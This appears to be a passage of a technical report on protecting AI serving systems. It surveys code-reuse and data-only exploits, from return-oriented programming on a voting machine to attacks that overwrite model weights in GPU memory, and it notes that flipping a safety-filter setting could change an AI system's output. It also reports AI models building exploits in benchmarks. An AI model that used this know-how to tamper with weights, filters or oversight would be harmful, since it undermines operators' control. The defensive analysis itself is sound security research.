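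This definition does not require Turing completeness, which is a poor measure of danger. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) describes two programs built around TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and sketches a proof that both are Turing-complete. Yet one uses that capability to enforce its security policy, while the other leaks protected data.

Dullien's main example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. Anyone who submits the right password gets the matching secret. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who interacts with the server n times should have at most an n/2³² chance of obtaining someone else's secret. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and imagined an attacker who could pause the program at any moment and flip any one bit of its memory, apart from a few protected registers.

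The version that stores its pairs in linked lists, where each entry contains the location of the next, is exploitable. Flipping one bit in a link makes the server read its memory out of alignment and treat a stored secret as a password. After a few more ordinary requests, the server returns the victim's secret. The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches the whole array every time. Dullien proves that the ability to flip a bit gives an attacker no significant advantage against this version, because an attacker without it could do the same in at most 10,000 more steps, which is very few compared with the more than four billion possible passwords.

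Both versions implement the same intended machine, their code stays fixed throughout, and the attacker never diverts the control flow of either one. Only one is secure because the two programs arrange their writable data differently. Fixed code can therefore resist a powerful attacker, but not because it is fixed. The secure version is only 45 lines long. Inference code is far more complex, and Dullien expects complexity to favour the attacker.

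Attackers have used a weird machine against real phones. Beer and Groß (2022), of Google's Project Zero, analysed FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones that the research group Citizen Lab attributed to the surveillance company NSO. The attacker sent a PDF file disguised as a GIF image, and the victim did not have to click anything. A flaw in the phone's image decoder let the attacker build what Beer and Groß call "a powerful weird machine", which loaded the next stage of the attack. According to SecurityWeek, the file contained a virtual processor built from logical operations on pixels. The decoder's own code performed these operations. Roemer and colleagues had expected computation without code injection to be useful in practice on two platforms, one of which was the iPhone.

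This theory applies less well to language models. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares prompt injection to memory corruption because a model's inputs are also its commands. But when a model follows a planted instruction, the inference code may be working as its developers intended, without entering a weird state.

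## Machines whose code could not be rewritten at all

No software can change the main program of the AVC Advantage, the electronic voting machine that Roemer and colleagues named alongside the iPhone. The protection is built into the machine's circuit board, whereas W^X and sealing depend on an operating system to set them up. This makes the machine the closest precedent for a deployed AI system with permanently fixed code.

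The AVC Advantage is a direct-recording electronic voting machine, or DRE, whose hardware design dates from the early 1980s. Voters press buttons next to the candidates' names, and a computer records their choices in memory without producing a paper ballot. In *Can DREs Provide Long-Lasting Security?*, Checkoway, Feldman and colleagues (2009) used return-oriented programming to take control of an AVC Advantage and change the votes it held. Their machine came from a North Carolina county that had paid $5,200 each for its machines in 1997. The county auctioned them off ten years later, and Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, bought five for $82 in total.

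### The circuit board

The machine's processor, a Z80, can address 64 kilobytes of memory. The lower half is read-only memory (ROM), which holds the program, and the upper half is writable memory (RAM). If the program tries to write to the lower half, the write has no effect. If the processor tries to fetch an instruction from the upper half, the circuit board interrupts it, and the machine displays an error message and halts.

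Every address is therefore exactly one of executable or writable. This is the strict "exclusive or" that the name W^X suggests and that operating systems do not enforce. An address also cannot switch from one to the other, because the machine has no equivalent of the call that lets a desktop program change its pages' permissions.

The software can change which memory some addresses refer to. The three original ROM chips hold 192 kilobytes, far more than fits in the lower half of the address space, so the program switches 16-kilobyte segments from these chips in and out of part of that half as needed. It can also switch the top kilobyte of the upper half between different parts of the writable memory. Neither kind of switch makes ROM writable or RAM executable.

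### A full set of gadgets in 16 kilobytes

Earlier researchers had built Turing-complete gadget sets from about a megabyte of library code. Checkoway and colleagues used only the 16 kilobytes of code and data in the BIOS, the software that starts the machine and controls its devices. On a Z80, every byte is a valid instruction or the start of one, so the processor can decode any stretch of memory as instructions.

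The researchers found usable sequences with a search program like Shacham's and assembled the gadgets by hand. The gadgets worked like a small programming language with 39 instructions, some of which operated the displays and memory cartridges. The researchers tested them by having the voting machine print a list of numbers, sort it and print it again. Another team had previously made gadgets from less than two kilobytes of code on a different device, but that set was not Turing-complete. Inference code is much larger than 16 kilobytes, so its developers are unlikely to prevent code reuse by removing the useful fragments.

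The researchers had no source code, and their only documentation was what the manufacturer, Sequoia Voting Systems, had put on its website. They traced the circuits and read the program from the ROM chips. They developed almost all of the attack in a simulator, and it worked the first time they tried it on the real machine. The project took less than 16 person-months, and they estimated that repeating it would cost about $100,000.

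They had needed a flaw to get in, and finding one took some time. Much of the code handled cartridge data safely, but one program, not normally used in elections, had a buffer overflow in the way it read a certain type of auxiliary cartridge. An attacker with a few minutes' access to the machine before an election could exploit this with a specially prepared cartridge.

The demonstration program took up just over 3.2 kilobytes, all of it in writable memory. It let the machine's own voting software run the election, then moved half of one candidate's votes to another candidate after the polls closed.

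The AVC Advantage predates return-oriented programming by about two decades and had none of the defences that researchers later developed against that technique. The experiment therefore tests fixed code without those defences.

### What the read-only memory achieved

The researchers never altered the machine's program. Anyone who later compared the ROM chips with the originals would have found them identical.

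This made recovery much easier. On an ordinary PC, an intruder can save a malicious program to disk and have it run at every startup. The AVC Advantage has nowhere to save such a program because it runs instructions only from ROM. Checkoway explained in UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Take Over Electronic Voting Machine with New Programming Technique* (2009) that after a restart from ROM "the exploit is gone" and the original behaviour returns.

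Restarting the machine ends the attacker's control because it resets the stack, so the processor no longer follows the attacker's list of addresses. Cutting the power is not enough by itself, because a battery preserves the contents of main memory.

This works only if the machine actually restarts. In the attack that UC San Diego describes, the machine appears to be off overnight and to start normally in the morning, but it runs the attacker's program the whole time. An operator who relies on restarting therefore needs a way to force a restart that the running software can't block or fake.

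A restart also brings back the original flaw, so the same cartridge would work again. The flaw could last for decades, because the researchers put the service life of a voting machine at 20 or 30 years. *Louisiana courts more voting system vendors ahead of 2028 elections* (Muller, 2026) reports that Louisiana's machines are 35 years old and that many have broken beyond repair because parts are no longer available. The state hopes to start using replacements in some parishes in 2027. The Louisiana Secretary of State's *Review administration & history* lists the AVC Advantage as its election-day machine. Checkoway and colleagues tested an older version of that machine and did not know whether later versions had the same flaw.

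If an intruder's control of an AI company's server existed only in working memory, the company could likewise remove the intruder by restarting the server from weights and code that the server cannot overwrite. The flaw the intruder exploited would remain until the company repaired it.

### The votes

The voting machine has to record votes as people cast them, so it cannot store those votes in read-only memory. According to Verified Voting's *AVC Advantage*, it stores them in three sets of battery-powered RAM, one of which is on a removable cartridge. Software detects each button press and selects which candidate's total to increase, since no wire connects a candidate's button to a counter.

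Keeping several copies protects against a failed chip or a lost cartridge, but it gives little protection against an attacker who controls the processor, because the processor can write to every copy. The demonstration program changed both the vote totals and the records of individual ballots so that they matched, and the machine's built-in consistency checks found nothing wrong.

The attacker's program then gave up control, and the official software printed the election report. The machine was now running its original code in the intended order, but the report was false because the stored votes were false. Even perfect protection of the code and its execution from that point on would not have corrected the result.

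Shacham, one of the researchers, recommended paper ballots read by optical scanners, or at least a separate paper record. Officials could then check the count against paper that the machine's software could not rewrite. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a record of its actions that neither the model nor its serving software could alter.

### Rewritable parts in a later version

A lawsuit over New Jersey's use of paperless machines led to a second study, for which a court gave a team of experts a month in 2008 to examine a newer version of the AVC Advantage and its source code. *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine* (Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2009) confirmed that software could not modify the ROM. But a person could replace a chip by hand, and Appel did so in under seven minutes.

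The ROM included a simple checksum, a number calculated from its contents that should change if the contents change. The researchers' substitute chip gave the same number. A stronger check stored in the same ROM would not have helped, because anyone who replaced the chip would also replace the check.

The newer version had a second computer that read ballots aloud for voters who could not use the main panel. Its program was in flash memory, which software can rewrite. Appel and colleagues replaced that program by inserting an ordinary audio-ballot cartridge and using the machine's own update mechanism. This computer handled only audio votes in the version they examined, but it ran the whole election in the next model. The design had thus lost much of the benefit of fixed code, because an attacker no longer had to defeat the ROM.

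The second computer also made restarting a less reliable way to recover. At start-up, the main program exchanged messages with the second computer, and the code that received those messages had a buffer overflow. Appel and colleagues found no way to take control through this flaw, but they could crash the main program with it. Malicious software in the flash memory could therefore prevent the machine from starting properly at every restart, even though the ROM was intact. A restart gives a clean system only if the start-up code can safely handle whatever writable data it reads.

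Code that can't be rewritten also keeps its ordinary bugs. In New Jersey's February 2008 presidential primary, at least 37 voting machines reported more votes in one party's contest than there were voters taking part in it. The source code confirmed the cause: a poll worker who pressed an extra button could give a voter the wrong party's ballot. New Jersey used about 11,000 of these machines, and correcting a program in ROM means replacing chips in each one.

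### Operating systems with protected kernel code

Operating system developers have tried to give kernels similar protection without putting them in ROM. They use a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system and has greater control over memory. An intruder who takes over the kernel still cannot change permissions that the hypervisor sets.

In *Return-Oriented Rootkits*, Hund, Holz and Freiling (2009) set out to bypass two such systems, NICKLE and SecVisor, which are meant to keep out rootkits (malicious programs that hide inside an operating system). Before a piece of kernel code first runs, NICKLE checks its hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the code) against an approved list. It keeps a copy of the approved code where the kernel cannot reach it. SecVisor enforces W^X on the kernel from a layer beneath it.

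The researchers automated the whole process of building a return-oriented attack. Their software searched a machine's kernel and drivers for gadgets, then compiled programs from a language similar to C into lists of addresses. It found the gadgets it needed on all ten Windows machines they tested. One of the resulting programs took almost 22 seconds to sort 500,000 numbers, about 135 times as long as an ordinary program, though a rootkit rarely needs to do that much work.

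Their example rootkit hid a running program by changing only the kernel's data. Windows keeps one list of running programs for display and another for dividing up the processor's time. The rootkit removed the program from the display list, so the program kept running but no longer appeared in the Task Manager.

The attack depends on an existing flaw in the kernel or a driver, so Hund and colleagues wrote a flawed driver for their demonstration. Their rootkit ran on Windows, while SecVisor protected a modified version of Linux, so the case against SecVisor rests on the argument that SecVisor checks only for new code. They also left more persistent functions, such as hiding files, to future work.

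Fifteen years later, *Page-Oriented Programming* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) described an attack on Linux kernels that had stronger protection. A hypervisor kept the code pages non-writable, and control-flow integrity checked jumps and calls whose destinations the kernel computed as it ran. The researchers changed the page tables, which map each virtual address to a physical page, without modifying the code pages.

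Suppose a kernel function contains a call to a fixed address. The call instruction is in a non-writable page, so an attacker cannot edit it. But if the attacker changes the page table entry for that address, the same call leads to a different page of genuine kernel code. The hypervisor allows this because the page is approved for execution. The control-flow check doesn't apply either, because the destination is written into the code rather than computed. The check's designers assumed that such a destination could not change while the code was read-only.

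Han and colleagues gave an ordinary user's program full administrator rights by rearranging pages this way. They assumed a serious flaw that already let the attacker read and write kernel memory at will. Even with that access, the attacker could not modify the non-writable pages, but could change where in the address space they appeared.

The remedy is to protect the page tables as well. Intel added a feature for this in its 12th-generation processors that has the hypervisor manage address translation. When the researchers wrote their paper, Windows 11 supported the feature but Linux did not, and older processors lacked it. Software can also protect page tables, but frequent updates to the tables then slow the system down.

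### Stored code and executed code

These attacks left the stored code intact but changed what the processor executed. The difference can be written down. Let c(x) be the instruction stored at physical location x, and let m(a) be the physical location that address a leads to. A program that visits the addresses a₁, a₂, a₃, … executes

c(m(a₁)), c(m(a₂)), c(m(a₃)), …

Read-only memory and non-writable pages protect the integrity of stored code by keeping it as its developers left it. The voting machine attack and the return-oriented rootkit used false data on the stack to change the order in which instructions ran. Page-oriented programming changed the mapping from virtual addresses to physical memory. Integrity of execution therefore requires unchanged code, the correct mapping, and an order of instructions that the program's design allows.

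None of these attacks changed the stored code, so a hash of it would have matched throughout. Checking the hash can still detect a replaced chip or a modified file, as long as the attacker cannot also replace the check.

The same distinction applies to weights. If a serving program finds its weights through an address in writable memory, an intruder could change that address to point to a different set of numbers. The approved weights would be untouched, and their hash would still match. Building the model into silicon could remove the address, but the context would still be in writable memory.

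## Defences added after code reuse, and attacks that use only data

A return-oriented attack changes the order in which a program's code runs without modifying the code, so one defence is to check the order. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed a way to do this two years before Shacham's paper, when attackers were already diverting programs into library functions. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks that a program's jumps, calls and returns go only to destinations fixed in advance.

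### Checking jumps against a call graph

Most jumps and calls have their destination written into the instruction. A tool can check these destinations once, before the program runs, because W^X then keeps the instructions from changing. Other destinations are computed, meaning the program reads them from a register or from memory as it runs. Returns work this way, and so do calls through a function pointer, which is a stored address of a function.

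Abadi and colleagues explain their method with a program of four small functions. The function *sort2* puts two lists in order by calling *sort* on list *a* and then on list *b*. To compare two numbers, *sort* calls another function through a pointer that *sort2* supplies. The pointer leads to *lt* ("less than") for the first list and *gt* ("greater than") for the second. The calls form a small graph:

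sort2 → sort → lt or gt

The program has three kinds of computed transfer, each with its own set of allowed destinations.

| Transfer | Allowed destinations |
|---|---|
| *sort* calls a comparison function | The start of *lt* or the start of *gt* |
| *lt* or *gt* returns | The point in *sort* just after that call |
| *sort* returns | The point in *sort2* after the first call, or the point after the second |

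Let T(s) be the set of destinations allowed from an instruction s. Whenever the program is about to go from s to d, CFI requires that

d ∈ T(s).

To enforce this, a rewriting tool puts an identifying number at each allowed destination. Before each computed transfer, it adds a few instructions that check the number at the destination and stop the program if it is wrong. In the example, 17 marks the starts of *lt* and *gt*, and 55 marks the two return points in *sort2*.

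Suppose an attacker replaces *sort*'s return address with the address of a gadget in the middle of another function. The gadget isn't marked with 55, so the program stops before the gadget runs. The same check stops a return to the beginning of a libc function. The attacker can't reach a gadget by overwriting the function pointer either, because the gadget isn't marked with 17.

Some diversions still pass the check. The attacker can swap *lt* for *gt*, since both are marked with 17, and the first list comes out in the wrong order. The attacker can also make the second call to *sort* return to the point after the first call. The program then sorts *b* again, and an attacker who can repeat this turns straight-line code into a loop. Each step satisfies d ∈ T(s), although the program would never take those steps in that order by itself.

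Real programs have much larger sets of allowed destinations. In the 2005 implementation, a computed call could go to any function whose address was used as a value anywhere in the program.

CFI still stopped every attack in a set of 18 published buffer-overflow tests, which Abadi and colleagues had adapted and extended to cover code reuse. They also examined well-known real exploits by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped nearly all of them. The exceptions included the Nimda worm, which launched a command shell by exploiting a mistake in how programs interpreted web addresses, without any illegal jump. The added checks made standard benchmark programs 16 percent slower on average and 45 percent slower at worst.

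### Why the checks need non-writable code

CFI's checks are instructions inside the program they protect, so an attacker who could write to the program's code could erase them. Abadi and colleagues therefore assume that code is not writable. They also assume that data cannot run as code, because otherwise an attacker could write new instructions, put the expected number in front of them and jump there. W^X provides both conditions as long as nobody can change the permissions.

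The assumption is explicit in their mathematical proof that CFI works on a simplified computer. The state of that computer is its code memory C, its data memory D, its registers R and the address p of the next instruction. Leaving aside some registers that the attacker may also change, an attack is a step of the form

(C, D, R, p) → (C, D′, R, p)

where D′ can be anything at all. The attacker may rewrite the whole of data memory at any moment, but C is the same on both sides of the arrow.

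Later work showed how much CFI depends on code staying unwritable. In 2015 Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, in *Control-Flow Bending*, got past a loose form of CFI by making the program call the function that changes page permissions, which made its code writable again. Hu, Shinde and colleagues, in *Data-Oriented Programming* (2016), defeated one CFI implementation by changing the permissions of read-only pages. Sealing is meant to prevent such permission changes. CFI therefore gave operating systems another reason to keep W^X and to enforce it more strictly than they had at first.

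### Where these defences ship

Control-flow checks are now common, though many are looser than the one in the example. Since 2014, Windows has included Control Flow Guard, which checks computed calls but not returns. Intel's indirect branch tracking and Arm's branch target identification are basic checks built into the processor that require computed jumps and calls to land on specially marked instructions. Such checks prevent jumps into the middle of a function but do little to limit which function a jump or call can reach.

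Carlini and colleagues tested a loose policy on a deliberately vulnerable program of a few dozen lines and the libraries it loaded. The policy let a return go to any instruction that followed a call. It cut the possible destinations from about 1.85 million to 19,611 and the available gadgets by about 99 percent, from 128,929 to 1,462. Five of the remaining gadgets were still enough for arbitrary code execution.

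A shadow stack is a second, protected copy of the return addresses. At each return, the program or the processor uses the copy to make sure the function goes back to its most recent caller. In the example, the second call to *sort* could then return only to the point after that call, which removes the loop. Abadi and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 21 percent for a software version combined with CFI. Intel has built shadow stacks into its processors since 2020, and both Windows and Linux can use them for ordinary programs. Arm has specified an equivalent, the Guarded Control Stack.

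Pointer authentication protects stored addresses with cryptography. The processor calculates a short code from the address and a secret key, puts it in unused bits of the pointer, and checks it before the program uses the address. An attacker who overwrites the pointer without knowing the key will probably produce a code that fails the check. Pointer authentication is part of the Arm architecture, and Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) dates its first use in Apple's chips to the A12 in 2018. In Apple's original version, differences in timing could reveal a valid code.

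Address randomisation loads a program's code, libraries and stack at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where the gadgets are. PaX introduced it, and all the major desktop and phone operating systems now use some form of it. It performs no checks, and it fails if the attacker can learn an address, perhaps through a second flaw that leaks the contents of memory. Abadi and colleagues objected to relying on secrets for this reason.

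Execute-only memory makes such leaks less useful. Code pages are normally readable as well as executable, so an attacker who can make a program disclose its memory can search the code for gadgets. Removing read permission prevents the program from reading the instructions as data but still lets the processor run them. OpenBSD adopted this for program code on several kinds of processor in 2023. Execute-only memory does not hide return addresses on the stack, because the stack has to be readable.

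Memory tagging acts earlier, when the program makes the faulty access. The allocator gives each block of memory a secret tag and puts the same tag in the pointer to that block. The hardware compares the two on every access, and if they differ, the operating system can end the program. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next fails. The allocator also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so pointers left over from the previous use no longer match. Arm published the original specification in 2019. Apple judged it too weak for use against attackers and worked with Arm on a stricter version, released in 2022. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement combines that version with allocators that keep different types of data apart. It arrived in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025, covering the kernel and more than 70 other system processes,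 and Apple now lists it for all processors from the A19 and M5 onwards. Apple describes the effect on speed as minimal but gives no figure. Google offers tagging on Android to users who join a programme for people at particular risk.

### Attacks in which every jump is legal

Carlini and colleagues asked whether the weaknesses of CFI came from loose policies or from the idea itself. They defined the strictest fixed policy that would not break a program. It allows a transfer only if some harmless run of the program makes it. Nobody knows how to build this, so they checked by hand that each transfer in their attacks also occurred in normal use. They assumed that the attacker could write anything to the program's data, but only once.

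The researchers found that powerful attacks were still possible under CFI against five of the six real programs they examined. They call the method control-flow bending because the attacker steers the program along paths that CFI permits. Returning from the second call of *sort* to the first return point is a small example. Adding a shadow stack stopped arbitrary code execution in three of the six programs. The researchers concluded that CFI without a shadow stack is broken.

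Some ordinary library functions remained dangerous even with this defence in place. An attacker who controlled the inputs to a single call to *printf*, the C function that formats text for output, could use it to perform any computation. *Printf* in effect interprets a small language of formatting instructions, one of which writes to memory. Hu and colleagues point out that developers can remove this particular danger by restricting that instruction, which Linux and Windows already allowed.

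The strict policy did defeat some attacks completely. An old flaw in the Apache web server had let attackers reach a function pointer on some systems. Carlini and colleagues found that, with CFI in place, attackers could no longer change that pointer to any useful effect, so they never gained a foothold.

Hu and colleagues went further by leaving every return address and function pointer untouched. Researchers already knew that altering ordinary data could do serious harm. One well-known attack on a file server changed a stored user number to the administrator's, so the server kept its special privileges when it should have dropped them. It was unclear whether such attacks could do more than change or leak a few important values.

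To see how they could, imagine a server that adds the size of each incoming message to a running total, inside a loop. Its code performs

total ← total + size

on every pass. The program finds both numbers through pointers, and an overflow lets the attacker change these. If M[x] is the content of memory at address x, the same instruction now performs

M[p] ← M[p] + M[q]

for any addresses p and q the attacker likes. The program has become an adding machine for someone else's numbers. Hu and colleagues call an operation like this a data-oriented gadget. The loop lets the attacker use it repeatedly, with new addresses each time.

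Their search of nine real programs found 7,518 of these gadgets and 5,052 loops that could chain them together. They confirmed that attackers could reach 1,273 of the gadgets through publicly known flaws. Eight of the nine programs had gadgets for simulating arbitrary computation, and the researchers confirmed that two could support Turing-complete attacks. They also built three complete attacks that all worked with W^X and address randomisation on. One exchanged data with the server more than 700 times.

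Software found the gadgets, but there were too many possible combinations to search, so the researchers assembled the attacks partly by hand. Data-oriented gadgets are also harder to use than ordinary ones, because each must lie on a path that the program can legitimately take.

PaX's developers doubted in 2003 that a general defence against altered data could exist. Tighter control-flow checks offer little help, because every jump in a data-only attack goes to a destination the checks allow. In their 2021 survey, *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, Jaeger, Asokan and Yao still considered the threat inadequately addressed. The more promising approach is to stop the attacker from corrupting the data, as memory tagging tries to do. Apple acknowledges that tagging can miss an overflow within a block, because the whole block has one tag, but considers such flaws extremely rare.

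Besides the address of its weights, an AI server holds other data of this kind, such as a setting that switches on a safety filter. An attacker who changed that setting could alter the system's output without modifying the sealed code or causing an illegal jump.

### How much the added layers cost an attacker

Neither W^X nor CFI has stopped attackers from choosing what a program computes. W^X had the narrower purpose of keeping injected data from running as code, and it still does that where nobody can change the permissions, so attackers have had to find more laborious methods. The main argument for the layers built on top of W^X is likewise that they make attacks more laborious.

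Apple's evidence comes from its own attack team, which worked against Memory Integrity Enforcement from 2020 to 2025. The team took chains of exploits that spyware makers had used against Apple's systems and tried to rebuild them for protected devices. Such chains cost millions of dollars to develop. The team could not make any of them work, even after replacing the flaws that the protection blocked with new ones. However, Apple has an interest in the result, and attackers who know about the defence in advance may design their attacks differently.

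In May 2026 the security company Calif announced an exploit for the macOS kernel on an M5 machine with Memory Integrity Enforcement running. It gave an ordinary user account full administrator rights. The exploit was data-only, a type of attack that control-flow checks cannot detect. Calif found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May, with help from Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. The model found the flaws quickly because they were of familiar types, but getting past the new protection took human expertise. The attacker needed an account on the machine, so this was a lesser feat than breaking into a phone remotely.

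*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger experiment that measured how defences affect AI attackers. The researchers gave AI agents 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Each flaw came with an input that triggered it, and the agent had two hours to produce a working exploit. The researchers then repeated the successful cases with standard defences switched on.

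| Model | Exploits without the defences | Exploits with them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

Four other models had between 4 and 15 successes without the defences and none with them. The defences included address randomisation, secret values on the stack that reveal an overflow, and a sandbox inside V8. They stopped about 71 percent of the exploits by Mythos Preview, the stronger model, and 94 percent of GPT-5.4's. The experiment did not test CFI, shadow stacks or memory tagging. More time would probably have raised the number of successes, since Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after two hours in a longer run without the defences.

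Mythos Preview's return-oriented attack on FreeBSD weakens the case for any defence that relies on such work being slow and expensive. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's own report on the model, that another exploit, for a Linux flaw that developers had already fixed, took half a day and cost less than $1,000. The FreeBSD attack succeeded partly because the kernel did not randomise its address and the vulnerable function had no secret value guarding its stack. Linux had more layers of defence, and after several thousand attempts the model had not remotely exploited any of the flaws it found there. It did succeed from accounts on the same machine, often by combining two or more flaws.

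The report distinguishes defences that make an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier, and predicts that the first kind will lose much of its value. It classes W^X and kernel address randomisation as hard barriers. Randomisation is a doubtful example, because the model repeatedly got past it by using one flaw to leak an address and another to write to memory. W^X fits better, because the processor won't run an instruction from a non-executable page however many times an attacker tries.

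In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) predicted in May that models with these abilities would be widely available within six to twelve months. Anyone locking an AI system's code should therefore give little weight to how many hours of expert work an attack would take. Sealed permissions still help protect the pages they cover from being rewritten when attacks need little expert work, but they don't protect data outside those pages. AI models can also help developers find and repair the flaws that would let an attacker corrupt that data.

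## Who can write to weights and inference code in GPU memory

Sealing a program's code pages protects only memory attached to the CPU. On a typical AI server, the weights and the routines that do most of the arithmetic are in the GPU's own memory. The GPU accesses that memory through its own page tables, so the CPU's page permissions don't restrict what a GPU routine can change.

### From disk to GPU memory

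A model starts out as a set of files on disk. File permissions determine who can change them, usually the account that owns them, an administrator, and any update software the operator has authorised. A change to these files survives a restart because the server loads the altered files when it starts again.

At start-up, the serving program reads the files into host memory, the memory attached to the CPU. The program normally has write permission for those pages. The operating system's kernel can also write to them, and so can an administrator with debugging tools, even if the program has sealed them.

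The program then copies the weights to the GPU. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) describes how this works in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. The program asks the GPU driver, the operating system component that controls the device, for a buffer in GPU memory and copies the weights into it. The driver loads the GPU code. The weights stay in place between requests, so any damage to them affects every later request.

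The buffer is in a region called global memory, so every GPU routine in the program can read and write it until the program frees it. A routine that only needs to read the weights can therefore overwrite them if a bug gives it the wrong address.

Other programs on the same GPU normally can't reach the buffer, because each program has its own page tables. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the components that have more power than an ordinary GPU program. The driver runs with the kernel's privileges on the CPU, allocates GPU memory and writes the GPU's page tables. A small processor on the GPU runs trusted firmware, built-in software that starts the device and manages its resources.

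| Where the weights are | Software that can write to them |
|---|---|
| Files on disk | Programs run by the files' owner or an administrator, including update software |
| Host memory | The serving program, the operating system's kernel, an administrator's debugging tools |
| GPU memory | Every GPU routine in the serving program, the GPU driver, the GPU's firmware |

GPU routines follow much the same path. Some are stored on disk as machine code for a particular GPU, and others in an intermediate form that NVIDIA's software compiles for the machine's GPU.

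### What a lock on CPU code leaves out

If an operator seals every executable page of the serving program on the CPU, the seal doesn't cover the weights in host memory, because they are data. It also doesn't cover the copy of the weights in GPU memory, because the GPU doesn't use the CPU's page tables.

The CPU handles GPU routines as data because it copies them to the GPU and never executes them itself. A page of host memory that holds GPU code can therefore be writable without breaking W^X. The CPU can even compile new GPU routines without the exception to W^X that browsers need for their just-in-time compilers, so W^X on the CPU does not restrict what a GPU compiler produces.

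The lock would still protect the part of the serving program that runs on the CPU. That part accepts requests and selects the routines that the GPU runs.

### Making weights read-only after loading

W^X lets weights stay writable, so locking them takes a stricter rule, which can start to apply only once the model has loaded. Let L be the moment when loading ends. For every page p that holds weights, and every time t after L, the rule is:

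not writable(p, t) and not executable(p, t).

For every page q that holds GPU code, it is:

not writable(q, t).

Loading here includes any compiling of GPU routines at start-up.

The serving program must not be able to undo this, because an intruder who took control of the program could then undo it too. The GPU driver is a natural place to enforce the rule, since it writes the GPU's page tables and runs outside the serving program. At L, the driver would mark the pages read-only and from then on reject any request to make them writable, much as Linux does for pages sealed with mseal.

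The driver would also have to consider every address that leads to the weights. A permission applies to an address, and two addresses can lead to the same physical memory. Let m(a) again be the physical location that address a leads to, and let W be the set of locations that hold weights. The lock then requires that, for every address a in every program's page tables,

if m(a) is in W, then a is not writable.

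The key-value cache and other intermediate values still have to change, so the serving program would need to keep them in separate pages. This should not be difficult, since vLLM, for example, already sets up its cache after loading the weights.

Even with all this in place, the driver could still change the weights, and so could anyone able to replace it. An operator who did not want to trust the driver would need to enforce the rule from below the operating system, much as some hypervisors protect kernel code.

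### GPUs without W^X

Guo and colleagues found that data pages were executable and code pages were writable on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested. These GPUs lacked the basic protection that ordinary PCs gained in the early 2000s.

Earlier studies of older GPUs, published between 2016 and 2021, had reported that an attacker could not run injected code on them, either because code and data had separate addresses or because data pages were not executable. NVIDIA had made major changes to its designs since those GPUs, starting with the Volta generation in 2017, so Guo and colleagues tested the claim again. They copied the contents of GPU memory and reconstructed the page tables from the copy.

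The researchers tested for code injection by overwriting a return address so that it pointed to data they had placed in GPU memory. The GPU executed the data as instructions when it was in global memory or on the stack, but not when it was in the small, fast memory that groups of GPU threads share. The page table format has no execute bit, so the GPU cannot check whether a page is meant to hold code.

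Next, they wrote to a page of code and confirmed that its contents had changed. The page table format includes a read-only bit, but they found that the driver had left it unset on every page, including code pages. When they set the bit on a page while a program was running, it blocked all writes to that page.

The results were the same on five GPUs from four generations: the Tesla V100, GeForce RTX 2070, GeForce RTX 3080, A100 and GeForce RTX 4090. The drivers dated from July 2021 to March 2024.

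### An attack on a neural network's weights

Guo and colleagues attacked an image-recognition service running on an A100 GPU in a virtual machine, a common arrangement in cloud computing. The attacker was a remote user who could only send images. An image larger than the program expected overflowed a buffer on the GPU, which let the attacker overwrite a return address and then change weights in the model's first layer.

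The researchers added the overflow themselves because they had found no such flaw in real AI frameworks, so their experiment measures how much damage one could do but not how easily an attacker could find one. They think AI frameworks probably do contain exploitable flaws, and they cite an earlier survey that found 13 buffer overflows in 175 commonly used GPU programs.

In the first version of the attack, the oversized image contained new GPU code that replaced weights with large values the attacker chose. Changing a tenth of the first layer's weights was enough to reduce a vision transformer's accuracy from 93.6 percent to 0.1 percent, the rate expected from random guessing among a thousand categories. A more resistant model fell from 85 percent to 58 percent. The attack could also reduce three small language models to guessing.

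In the second version, the attacker repeatedly ran a gadget from NVIDIA's own library that wrote a number to memory, so no code had to be injected. The attacker could choose the address but not the number, which happened to be small and close to typical weight values. The vision transformer still scored 88.5 percent after the attack had overwritten every weight in its first layer. Two other models fell to about 10 percent, the level of guessing among ten categories, but only after the attack had changed the whole layer.

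W^X on the GPU would have stopped the first version of the attack but not the second, which ran only existing code. Making the weight pages read-only would have kept both from changing the model, because each ended with an ordinary write to one of those pages.

### Code reuse on a GPU with W^X

Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert (2025), in *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda*, asked what an attacker could do if GPUs had W^X. Their test card, an NVIDIA Quadro T400, did not support it, so they assumed it was in place and used only code already in GPU memory. They also assumed that user input could trigger a memory flaw in one of the program's GPU routines.

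Guo and colleagues found 52 possible gadgets in the library code that accompanies every CUDA program, and judged that these were not enough for arbitrary computation. GPU instructions have a fixed length and alignment, which makes unintended instructions hard to find. GPU functions also tend to keep their return address in a register, so many code fragments never load a new address from the stack and are of little use to an attacker.

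Roels and colleagues found 278 gadgets in the runtime library, 64 of them distinct. They could also use fragments that others had dismissed, by pairing such a fragment with a gadget that loads return addresses for both, so that the two run in sequence. These combinations made the set Turing-complete, so an attacker could carry out any computation on the GPU using only NVIDIA's code.

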